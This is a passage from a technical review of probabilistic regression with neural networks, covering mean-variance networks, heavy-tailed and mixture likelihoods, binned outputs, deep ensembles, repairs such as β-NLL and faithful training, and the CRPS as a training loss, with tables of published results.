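Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, compared Gaussian mean-variance networks with networks that output 19 quantiles and assume no particular distribution shape. For daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations, the quantile networks had a lower CRPS at 836 stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. Their advantage in calibration was clearer. Among 350 stations in the Americas, the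 quantile networks had PIT histograms consistent with a flat one at 55 stations, compared with 11 for the Gaussian networks.

On satellite measurements of rainfall, the mean-variance network had the worst CRPS of all the methods, including a network trained with MSE to output a single number. Rainfall is never negative and its distribution is strongly skewed, so a Gaussian fits it poorly. If the assumed distribution is wrong enough, a network that predicts a spread can score worse than one that doesn't.

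### Heavier tails

The method works with any distribution that has a formula for its density. The network outputs the distribution's parameters, and the loss is minus the log of the density at the observed value. The choice of distribution affects how heavily the loss penalizes large errors.

A Laplace distribution with centre μ and scale b has the loss log(2b) + |y − μ|/b. This loss is lowest on average when μ is the median of the target and b is the average absolute error. A Student-t distribution has even heavier tails, controlled by its degrees of freedom, ν. Apart from a constant, its loss is log σ + ½(ν + 1) log(1 + (y − μ)²/(νσ²)), which grows only logarithmically for large errors. The table compares the losses, with every scale set to 1.

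| Distribution | Loss, residual of 1 | Loss, residual of 10 | Gradient for μ, residual of 1 | Gradient for μ, residual of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.42 | 50.92 | 1 | 10 |
| Laplace | 1.69 | 10.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.54 | 9.13 | 1 | 0.48 |

The Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t losses have equal gradients at a residual of 1. At a residual of 10, the Gaussian gradient is ten times larger, the Laplace gradient is the same, and the Student-t gradient is half as large.

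The losses also differ in how much an outlier changes the learned scale. With 100 residuals of size 1, the best scale is 1 for all three losses. If one residual is 10 instead, the best Gaussian standard deviation rises by 41%, the Laplace scale by 9% and the Student-t scale by 2%. Heavy-tailed losses therefore suit data with occasional faulty measurements. If the large errors are real and matter to the user, a scale that barely changes is acceptable only because the heavy tails already allow for them.

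### Several peaks

For targets with several peaks, Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, replaced the single Gaussian with a weighted sum of Gaussians. For one target, the network outputs three numbers per component. A softmax function turns one set of outputs into positive weights αᵢ that sum to 1, an exponential makes the standard deviations σᵢ positive, and the centres μᵢ need no transformation. The loss is

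−log Σᵢ αᵢ N(y; μᵢ, σᵢ²),

where N is the Gaussian density. The gradient for each centre is the ordinary Gaussian gradient multiplied by the probability that this component produced the observation. Each component thus learns mostly from the observations near it, and different components can settle on different peaks.

Bishop demonstrated this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The network received a position for the arm's tip and had to predict the joint angles that reach it. Many positions can be reached with the elbow either up or down. A network trained with squared error predicted the average of these two solutions, which is an arm stretched out straight, and had a root-mean-square position error of 0.0578 for an arm of length 1. A mixture network with two components had an error of 0.0053.

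The number of components should be at least the number of peaks. Extra components did little harm in Bishop's preliminary experiments, since the network can give them negligible weight. But the unbounded loss is a greater risk with mixtures, because one component can shrink onto a single training point while another keeps the loss on the other points finite.

### Binned outputs

A network can also predict a distribution without assuming a formula for it, by dividing the range of the target into bins and outputting a probability for each, as a classifier would. If the observation falls in bin k, which has width w and predicted probability pₖ, the predicted density there is pₖ/w and the NLL is −log pₖ + log w. With bins of equal width, this is the usual cross-entropy of classification plus a constant. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the loss cannot fall below log w, which prevents the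 runaway collapse of the Gaussian case. The network can still overfit by putting nearly all its probability in the training target's bin.

Plain cross-entropy penalises a miss by one bin the same as a miss by fifty. *From Regression to Classification* (2025), which studies models that predict the energy of systems of atoms, uses a common remedy. It replaces each target with a narrow Gaussian centred on the true value and trains the network to match that Gaussian's histogram over the bins. The point prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

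This smoothing makes the predicted distribution too wide. The best histogram is the true distribution blurred by the smoothing Gaussian, so its variance is the sum of their variances. If the noise and the smoothing each have a standard deviation of 3 cm, the predicted standard deviation is 4.2 cm. The error is small when the smoothing is narrow.

Binned outputs can also improve accuracy slightly. *CLARE* (2026) trained a network to predict electron temperature as a distribution over 150 bins, and the distributions were wider during a solar storm than in quiet conditions. The network was 6.46% more accurate in quiet periods and 0.48% more accurate during the storm than the same network trained with MSE on a single output, though the MSE version limited the variance of outliers better.

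Rudenko and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 18 training objectives on 41 tabular datasets. They tuned each objective separately on every dataset and retrained the best configuration with 15 random seeds. On a plain network, only smoothed bins and quantile losses stood out from a well-tuned MSE baseline. Gaussian NLL and mixture density networks did not. The gains from smoothed bins were small and depended on the architecture:

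| Architecture | Median RMSE reduction from smoothed bins | Datasets better / tied / worse than MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MLP) | 0.65% | 19 / 17 / 5 |
| TabM | 0.54% | 17 / 19 / 5 |
| RealMLP | 0.12% | 13 / 17 / 11 |
| TabPack | 0.06% | 8 / 20 / 13 |

These results cover only the point prediction, so they show that a binned likelihood usually doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

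### Far from the data

The loss has one term for each training example, so it doesn't constrain the variance output far from the data. There, the variance depends on how the network extrapolates. A network trained on kitchen tables may predict a standard deviation of 1 cm for a boardroom table and be wrong by half a metre.

Near the data, the predicted variance estimates the average squared error, so it includes both noise and whatever the mean fails to fit. Nix and Weigend knew that the measurement noise in their laser data was only a small rounding error, so they could use large predicted variances to find where the network modelled the laser poorly. But the variances were too small for new data, where 88.0% of the errors were within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training data.

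Epistemic uncertainty therefore has to be estimated another way, and some methods build it into the output layer. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) does this for binned outputs by treating the scores that enter the softmax as random, with a variance that depends on the input. Where this variance is large, the method shrinks the scores, which flattens the predicted histogram.

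Deep ensembles, from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, are simpler. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five mean-variance networks on the full dataset, starting from different random weights and shuffling the examples differently. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. The combined prediction is an equal mixture of the five Gaussians. To make intervals easy to compute, they replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For M networks these are

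μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*².

By the law of total variance, disagreement between the networks' means widens the combined distribution. Suppose all five networks predict a standard deviation of 3 cm. For a familiar table, their means might differ by only a few millimetres, so the combined standard deviation stays at about 3 cm. For the boardroom table, they might predict means of 380, 395, 400, 410 and 415 cm. The variance of these means is 150 cm², so the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 150) = 12.6 cm.

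The original experiments separate the effect of learning a variance from that of averaging networks. The table shows the NLL on held-out test data.

| Dataset | Five MSE networks | One NLL network | Five NLL networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
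| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

On every dataset except naval propulsion, a single network that learned its variance did far better than an ensemble of five that did not. Going from one NLL network to five brought a much smaller gain, often within the variation between test splits. But these test examples resemble the training data, where epistemic uncertainty matters least. The paper's demonstration on 20 noisy points from y = x³ is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs, and there the ensemble helped more as inputs moved farther from the points.

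Disagreement between networks is still only an indication of the ensemble's error. If the boardroom table is 450 cm long, the ensemble above is off by four of its own standard deviations, because all five networks underestimated the length.

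## Why can likelihood training make the mean worse, and what repairs it?

A mean-variance network trained with the Gaussian NLL often predicts the mean worse than a network trained with MSE, even though the NLL is lowest at the true mean and variance. The gradient for the predicted mean μ is (μ − y)/σ², where σ² is the variance the network predicts. Early in training, σ² reflects how badly the network fits the data as well as how noisy the data are. Where the fit is poor, the predicted variance grows, the gradient for the mean shrinks, and the fit stays poor.

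Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the failure in 2022 on a simple problem, fitting the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Training with MSE reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while training with NLL still gave a poor fit after 10 million. They also tried other optimiser settings in runs of 2 million updates, but none brought the RMSE below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

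### How the network gets stuck

The network first learns roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matches the residuals. This state is fairly stable because points above and below the line pull the mean in opposite directions, and the pulls cancel. Eventually the network starts to follow the waves in one part of the input range, and the predicted variance there falls towards the noise level.

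From then on the weights are very uneven. A flat line through waves of amplitude 0.4 leaves a mean squared residual of about 0.4²/2 = 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001. Because NLL divides the squared error by the predicted variance, a point in the fitted region gets about 800 times the weight of a point in the unfitted region. If the predicted variance matches the squared error, the NLL gradient is about 1/|μ − y|, so an error ten times larger produces a gradient ten times smaller, whereas under MSE a larger error always produces a larger gradient.

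Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in the training data. The NLL gradient for the mean is proportional to the MSE gradient on data where each point is sampled with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the sine example, uniform sampling would give each point a probability of 10⁻³, but the effective probability for points in the unfitted region fell to about 10⁻⁵.

*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) reproduced the sine failure and offered a second explanation, that the loss has many local minima. Its example has 100 observations around 2 with standard deviation 0.5, and 100 around 5 with standard deviation 0.1. The model may choose a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. MSE has a single minimum, at 3.5. The NLL has one near 2, where the model gives the second group a large variance, and another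 near 5, where it gives the first group a large variance. The minimum near 5 is lower by about 0.8 nats per observation, but gradient descent starting from a mean of 0 would stop near 2.

The poorly fitted points can be the ones that matter most. Seitzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict how an object moves in response to an agent's actions. With NLL, the errors split into several clusters. The networks predicted easy cases very accurately but left a long tail of hard cases, to which they assigned high uncertainty. These hard cases were the physical interactions that the model most needed to learn.

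Dividing by σ² can also cause the opposite problem. Stirn and Knowles point out that as the mean improves and the variance shrinks, tiny errors produce very large updates. Dividing by the shrinking variance effectively raises the learning rate during training, although stochastic gradient descent needs a falling one to converge. Sluijterman and colleagues limited the size of the gradients partly for this reason, and found that this made training much more stable.

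### Softening the weights

Besides replacing the likelihood with the CRPS, one can keep the likelihood and change its gradients. Seitzer and colleagues proposed the β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · [½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient operation, which makes the optimiser treat the enclosed value as a constant. The gradients are

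∂L_β/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

∂L_β/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ^(4−2β)).

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL. At β = 1 the variance cancels from the gradient for the mean, which becomes the MSE gradient (up to a constant factor). In code, the change to the training loop is small:

```
w    = stop_gradient(var) ** beta
loss = average of w * (0.5*log(var) + (y - mu)^2 / (2*var))
```

The stop-gradient is essential because without it, the β = 1 loss would be ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)², and the best variance would be the same for every input, however large the errors are.

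The table shows the effect of β in two regions of the sine example, one where the predicted standard deviation has reached 0.01 and one where it is still 0.28. The typical gradient is the gradient when the error equals one predicted standard deviation.

| β | Weight of a fitted point relative to an unfitted one | Typical gradient, fitted region | Typical gradient, unfitted region |
|---|---|---|---|
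| 0 (NLL) | 800 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (MSE weighting) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

With β = 0.5, easy and hard regions influence the mean about equally. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with this value, and using it, their networks learned the sine curve without difficulty. The extra factor makes the β-NLL a poor measure of model quality, so they advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

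They then compared the losses on 12 standard regression datasets from the UCI repository. The table gives test results for three of them. Lower is better throughout.

| Loss | Energy RMSE | Energy NLL | Naval RMSE | Naval NLL | Yacht RMSE | Yacht NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.25 | 3.22 | 0.0021 | −12.46 | 1.22 | 2.86 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1.12 | 2.41 | 0.0006 | −13.99 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
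| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1.54 | 3.37 | 0.0004 | −13.59 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| MSE | 0.92 | – | 0.0004 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Student-t | 2.26 | 2.46 | 0.0026 | −12.47 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| VBEM* | 1.08 | 1.91 | 0.0015 | −13.10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

On the energy data, β = 0.5 halved the RMSE of ordinary NLL training and closed most of the gap to MSE. On the small yacht dataset, β = 0.5 did worse than NLL, although the results varied a lot between data splits. MSE had the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12 datasets, compared with 5 for NLL, 7 for β = 0.5 and 9 for β = 1.

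The Student-t methods often predicted the whole distribution better. A plain Student-t likelihood was best or tied for best in NLL on 10 datasets, compared with 5 for β = 0.5. Stirn and Knowles's VBEM* also predicts a Student-t distribution but adds a prior on the precision (the inverse of the variance). Seitzer and colleagues conjecture that these methods do better because they allow for uncertainty about the variance, so a wrong variance is penalized less. However, a plain Student-t likelihood did little to improve the mean. Its RMSE on the energy data was 2.26, the same as with the Gaussian NLL. VBEM* improved both RMSE and NLL there, but it is harder to implement and needs random samples to evaluate the prior at each training step.

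Improving the mean can also make the likelihood worse. When Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to estimate depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the RMSE from 0.385 to 0.379, close to the 0.378 from MSE training, but raised the NLL from 4.52 to 7.50.

Another repair has the network predict the Gaussian's natural parameters, η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), instead of its mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) does this, following earlier work by Immer and colleagues. The loss is still the ordinary NLL, but its gradient with respect to η₁ is μ − y, with no division by the variance.

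### Training the mean exactly as under squared error

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a mean-variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained with squared error and no variance output.

Their method applies to a network in which shared layers feed two output heads, one for the mean and one for the variance. It makes two changes to the gradients. It multiplies the gradient for the mean by σ², which cancels the division, and it stops the variance gradient from reaching the shared layers. If h denotes the output of the shared layers, the equivalent loss is

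½(y − μ)² − log N(y; ⌊μ⌋, σ²(⌊h⌋)).

The squared error trains the shared layers and the mean head, and the likelihood trains only the variance head. The shared layers and mean head therefore receive the same updates at every step as in a network trained on squared error alone, provided both networks start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. This proves faithfulness for any gradient-based optimiser. The β-NLL with β = 1 lacks this guarantee because its variance gradient still alters the shared layers.

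Stirn and colleagues tested each change alone and both together on UCI datasets. The table shows held-out RMSE, with targets standardised to unit variance.

| Training method | Naval | Yacht | Concrete | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, mean only | 0.0247 | 0.0226 | 0.265 | 0.220 |
| NLL | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.315 | 0.227 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.0226 | 0.269 | 0.224 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0226 | 0.263 | 0.223 |
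| Rescaled mean gradient only | 0.207 | 0.135 | 0.293 | 0.235 |
| Blocked variance gradient only | 0.581 | 0.454 | 0.294 | 0.223 |
| Both changes | 0.0247 | 0.0226 | 0.265 | 0.220 |

On the naval data, the error was more than 20 times larger with NLL training than with MSE training. Neither change was enough alone, but together they reproduced the MSE result exactly, as the proof implies.

The comparison of calibration is much less informative. Stirn and colleagues gave the MSE baseline a standard deviation of 1 for every input, although its typical error on the naval data was 40 times smaller. The baseline's calibration error of 0.401, against 0.002 for their method, is mostly a result of this arbitrary choice. The table compares their results with a fairer baseline that uses the typical held-out error as its standard deviation, with its NLL calculated from the published RMSE.

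| Dataset | MSE, σ = 1 | MSE, σ = held-out RMSE | NLL training | Faithful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.94 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Superconductivity | 0.97 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0.29 |
| Red wine | 1.21 | 1.16 | 3.96 | 1.22 |
| Concrete | 0.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 2.81 |
| Boston housing | 0.97 | 0.23 | 2.04 | 17.4 |
| Yacht | 0.92 | −2.37 | 0.77 | −1.33 |

This baseline has a slight advantage, because in practice one would have to estimate σ from a separate validation set. Even so, a single standard deviation did about as well as the faithful method on three of these datasets and much better on the other three. The faithful method protects the mean, but its variance head still learns from training residuals. An NLL of 17.4 on the Boston data means some predicted variances were far too small.

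### What equal weights give up

Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that a mean trained as under MSE can never be more accurate than the MSE baseline, although other mean-variance networks sometimes are. When they predicted how strongly different guide RNAs suppress a gene, the β-NLL with β = 0.5 had a lower RMSE than MSE on two datasets (0.272 against 0.279, and 0.298 against 0.304).

Statistical theory predicts such gains when the noise level varies. Sluijterman and colleagues give the argument for a linear model, Y = Xb + U, where the noise U has a known covariance matrix Σ = BBᵀ. Multiplying both sides by B⁻¹ gives every observation the same noise variance. Least squares on this rescaled model is inverse-variance weighting when the errors are independent. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, it has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator of b. Its expected squared error on new data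 is therefore no higher than that of ordinary least squares at any input, so weighting helps even if the user only cares about ordinary MSE. For models in general, maximum likelihood has the same advantage in the limit of large data.

In the earlier example, with a noise standard deviation of 1 in half the data and 3 in the other half, inverse-variance weights cut the variance of the estimated mean from 5/n to 1.8/n. Weighting by 1/σ, as the β-NLL does at β = 0.5, gives 2.25/n. This keeps most of the reduction in variance and down-weights badly fitted regions far less than the full NLL does.

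This assumes that the predicted variance measures noise. Suppose the network fits the quiet half so badly that its predicted standard deviation there is 9 instead of 1. The noisy half then gets nine times the inverse-variance weight of the quiet half, and the variance of the estimate rises to 14.6/n, almost three times that of the plain average. The efficiency argument is therefore compatible with the failure on the sine curve, because it applies to a model with good variance estimates, which that network does not have yet.

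*Halo* provides recent evidence that learning a scale can improve point forecasts. It added a scale output to three forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. Two of the networks used the β-NLL with β = 0.5, and the third used a Laplace likelihood. Errors fell in 28 of 30 comparisons with the original point forecasters, and the average MSE fell by 2.6% to 16.5%. Both exceptions came from one network on the German market. *Halo* notes that this appears to contradict the results of Stirn and colleagues, who used much smaller networks and no time series. It does not settle when a learned scale helps.

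Weighting by inverse variance is a poor choice when a high predicted variance indicates scarce data. In age estimation from photographs, a model may predict a standard deviation of 2 years for a common age and 10 years for a clear photograph of an 80-year-old, because it has seen few of them. Under NLL, the second photograph has 1/25 of the weight of the first. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reverse the weighting. Their loss for the mean is

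(1 + w(y)·⌊σ⌋) · ½(y − μ)²,

where w(y) is larger for rarer target values, and a separate likelihood term with a fixed mean trains the variance. On two age datasets and one of protein mutations, the full method, which also reshapes the network's features, had the lowest error for rare targets on two of three measures and was competitive on the third. But if the rare cases are truly noisy, this loss gives the most weight to the least reliable observations.

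### Fitting the mean first

If the weights become useful only once the mean is good, the network can learn the mean before the variance. Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994, but popular methods such as deep ensembles skip the step. Sluijterman and colleagues solved the sine problem with a warm-up, in which they held the variance constant while the network learned the mean and then trained both outputs together.

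They also argued that the mean and the variance need penalties of different strengths, because one function may be much smoother than the other. For example, when the noise variance is constant, the mean usually still varies with the input. The table shows the RMSE with and without a warm-up. "Equal" means that both outputs had the same L2 penalty, and "separate" means that cross-validation chose a penalty for each output.

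| Dataset | No warm-up, equal | No warm-up, separate | Warm-up, equal | Warm-up, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.20 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Yacht | 8.87 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 6.41 | 6.57 | 5.93 | 5.83 |
| Boston housing | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Kin8nm | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.076 |

Both repairs had large effects on the energy and yacht data and little effect elsewhere. On the energy data, separate penalties alone worked as well as the warm-up. The best variance penalty was usually equal to the mean penalty or ten times larger, and never smaller. A strongly penalised variance cannot easily rise in one region to compensate for a poor fit, which may be why the separate penalty also solved the sine problem without a warm-up. The networks with a warm-up trained for two stages of 1,000 epochs and the others for one stage of 1,000, but Sluijterman and colleagues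 report that 1,000 epochs were enough for all the networks to converge.

In theory, training the mean and variance together after the warm-up is more efficient, because the mean then benefits from the likelihood's weighting of the errors. In these experiments, freezing the mean and fitting only the variance did about as well when the two had separate penalties, so the gain was too small to show up.

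*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) goes further by alternating, after the warm-up, between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed. It does this because the likelihood of a single observation has a finite maximum only if the mean is known.

Stirn and colleagues object to fully sequential training because someone has to decide when the mean has converged, and stopping too early harms all later training. Using two separate networks also means learning the same features twice. Their gradient changes avoid both problems by training the mean and variance at the same time.

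### When regularisation flattens the mean

A warm-up changes where joint training starts, but it can't help if the loss itself favours a flat mean. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped when this happens. They trained separate networks for the mean, with weights θ, and for the precision, with weights φ, using the loss

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²].

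Here ρ sets the weight of the data relative to the penalties, and γ sets the share of the total penalty that falls on the mean. Both lie between 0 and 1, so each combination is a point in a square. Wong-Toi and colleagues found five regions in this square.

| Region | Where it lies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both underfit | ρ near 0 | Constant | Constant |
| Variance explains everything | Most of the penalty on the mean | Flat | Follows the residuals |
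| Mean overfits | ρ near 1, or little penalty on the mean | Passes through the training points | Collapses towards zero |
| Variance overfits | Enough penalty on the mean, little on the variance | Does not overfit | Matches each residual exactly |
| Good fit | Between the others | Follows the data | Follows the noise |

The region with a flat mean resembles the stuck state of the sine curve, but the cause is different. On the sine curve, training stalls before it reaches the minimum of the loss, whereas in this region the flat mean is close to the minimum. For a large network, a small penalty on the mean can produce a flat mean, because treating the structure in the data as noise raises the loss only slightly when the variance is flexible. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained only the mean for the first half of every run and still found this region, so a warm-up does not remove it.

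To check that the map does not depend on one type of network, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalised how steeply these functions change, and solved for the best pair numerically. The resulting map had the same regions. The equations also show that the effective penalty at an input is the overall penalty divided by the density of the data there, so the fitted functions are simpler where data are sparse.

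Wong-Toi and colleagues search only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, because it runs from the corner where the mean is flat to the corner where it overfits and crosses the region of good fits. On standardised data, models chosen this way had a lower test MSE than β-NLL on the concrete (0.11 against 15) and yacht (0.01 against 340) datasets, and a slightly higher MSE on the power plant dataset (0.04 against 0.03).

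These gaps are weak evidence about the β-NLL in general. Always predicting the average would give an MSE of about 1 on standardised targets, so an error of 340 means that training diverged. Seitzer and colleagues obtained ordinary errors on the same datasets. The line search also failed on the Boston housing data, where its MSE of 1.22 was no better than a constant prediction's.

### Does the problem persist in modern networks?

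*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) compared the main repairs on larger networks, including a graph network for molecules and a transformer for tabular data, and generally did not find the optimisation failure. It trained each network until the mean was most accurate on held-out data, then multiplied the predicted variances by one factor fitted on the same data. The table shows two of its tasks, predicting an internal energy of small molecules and predicting house prices in California. Lower is better for the mean absolute error (MAE) and the NLL.

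| Method | Molecules, MAE | Molecules, NLL | Housing, MAE | Housing, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variance for all inputs | 5.64 | −2.85 | 0.308 | 0.663 |
| NLL | 5.89 | −2.93 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| NLL, natural parameters | 5.96 | −2.98 | 0.289 | 0.596 |
| β-NLL | 5.48 | −2.86 | 0.304 | 0.434 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | −2.32 | 0.303 | 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | 5.64 | −3.46 | 0.308 | 0.519 |

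The ordinary NLL raised the mean error by 4% on this molecular task and lowered it by 6% on the housing data, both small changes compared with the 20-fold increase on the naval data in 2022. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* suggests that earlier studies may have stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest. Because the variance overfits early, the validation NLL can reach its minimum before the mean has converged, which looks like an optimisation failure. Early stopping can't explain the poor fit on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough.

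The faithful method had a worse NLL on the molecules than using a single variance for all inputs. One likely reason is that its shared layers learn only to predict the mean. If the mean depends on one input feature and the noise on another, these layers can discard the second feature, which the variance head needs to predict the noise.

The method in the last row of the table avoids this by using earlier layers. It trains a network for the mean alone, freezes it, and fits a linear variance head to each layer using held-out data. It then combines the resulting Gaussians, which all share the same mean. On one molecular task, it needed 200 held-out examples to beat the networks that learned the mean and variance together. It also works on pretrained models that are too expensive to retrain. Replacing a single variance with this method lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for one large model of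 molecular energies and from −0.35 to −1.94 for another.

Without the rescaling on held-out data, all the jointly trained networks had extremely poor NLLs. Their predicted variances shrank almost to zero, although they often still ranked the inputs correctly from least to most noisy. Repairing the gradient for the mean doesn't prevent this, because the variance is still fitted to training residuals.

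*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) confirmed this in a different setting, where a network learns to infer a simulator's parameters from its output. It tested the β-NLL with β = 1, and a loss that combines MSE for the mean with a likelihood term for the variance. Both left the network overconfident and the error of the mean practically unchanged. The β-NLL improved the test log-likelihood by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the improvement from cross-fitting, which trains the variance on residuals from data not used to train the mean.

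## How does the CRPS work as a training loss?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the area between two curves. One is the predicted cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the predicted probability that the target is at most x. The other is a step at the observed value y. The definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise.

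Suppose a network predicts that a table is about 150 cm long, and the reading is 153 cm. The predicted cumulative distribution function F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around 150, and the reading is represented by a step from 0 to 1 at 153. The gap between them is F(x) to the left of 153 and 1 − F(x) to the right. Integrating the squared gap along the axis gives the CRPS in centimetres. A wide prediction centred on the reading leaves a gap of at most 0.5 on each side. A narrow prediction in the wrong place leaves a gap close to 1 over most of the distance between the prediction and the reading.

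Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the score to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and note that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. To see why, fix one threshold x. F(x) is then a forecast of the yes-or-no event that the target is at most x, and the squared gap is the Brier score, the standard squared-error score for such forecasts. If the true probability of the event is G(x), the expected squared gap is

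(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)),

which is lowest at F(x) = G(x). Integrating over all thresholds, the expected CRPS is ∫ (F − G)² dx plus a term that depends only on the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that second term is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This is the 0.56 that the ideal forecaster scored in the simulation at the start.

### Two other forms of the same score

The CRPS also equals

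E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the observation, and it is smallest when all the draws are at one point. The second term rewards draws that differ from one another. Squared error applied to each sampled prediction has no such reward, which is why it collapses the samples to a single value.

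The last form uses quantiles. The pinball loss of a predicted quantile ŷ at level q is

ρ_q(y, ŷ) = (y − ŷ)(q − 1{y ≤ ŷ}).

It charges q per unit when the observation is above the prediction and 1 − q per unit when it is below. If the predicted 90% quantile is 153 cm, a reading of 156 costs 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a reading of 150 costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The two pulls balance when 90% of the readings are below the prediction, so the true 90% quantile minimises the expected loss. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels:

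CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_q(y, F⁻¹(q)) dq.

If the model predicts a single value a, every draw equals a, so the second term of the distance form is zero and the score is the absolute error, |a − y|.

### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

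CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

If a model predicts μ = 150 cm and σ = 3 cm and the reading is 153 cm, then z = 1, Φ(1) = 0.841 and φ(1) = 0.242. The bracket is 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564 = 0.602, and multiplying by σ gives a CRPS of 1.81 cm, compared with 3 cm for a point prediction of 150 cm. With σ = 1 cm, the same reading gives 2.44 cm. Even a reading of exactly 150 cm gives 0.70 cm when σ = 3 cm.

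In code, only the spread output and the loss differ from the likelihood version:

```
sigma = softplus(linear_sd(h)) + 1e-6
z     = (y - mu) / sigma
loss  = average of sigma * (z*(2*Phi(z) - 1) + 2*phi(z) - 1/sqrt(pi))
```

A mixture of Gaussians with weights αᵢ, means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ also has a closed form. Let A(m, s²) = 2sφ(m/s) + m(2Φ(m/s) − 1), which is the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean m and variance s². The difference between draws from two Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so the distance form becomes

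CRPS = Σᵢ αᵢ A(y − μᵢ, σᵢ²) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ A(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²).

### From weather forecasting to neural networks

Forecasters used the CRPS to grade predictions long before anyone trained a network with it. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues derived the formula for the CRPS of a Gaussian in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, and used it to fit a model to five weather simulations for the Pacific Northwest of North America. The simulations' spread was too small, so they turned each set of five into one Gaussian, with a weighted average of the simulations as its mean and a linear function of their variance as its variance. They chose the coefficients that minimised the average CRPS on the preceding 40 days.

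Fitting the same model by minimizing the CRPS instead of maximizing the likelihood barely changed the scores. For temperature, the CRPS on new days was 1.606 instead of 1.615, and even the NLL was marginally better. The intervals changed more. Nominal 66.7% intervals contained 72.7% of the temperatures after the likelihood fit and 68.6% after the CRPS fit, which also made them 8% narrower. For air pressure, the coverage of both fits was within about 1.5 percentage points of the nominal level.

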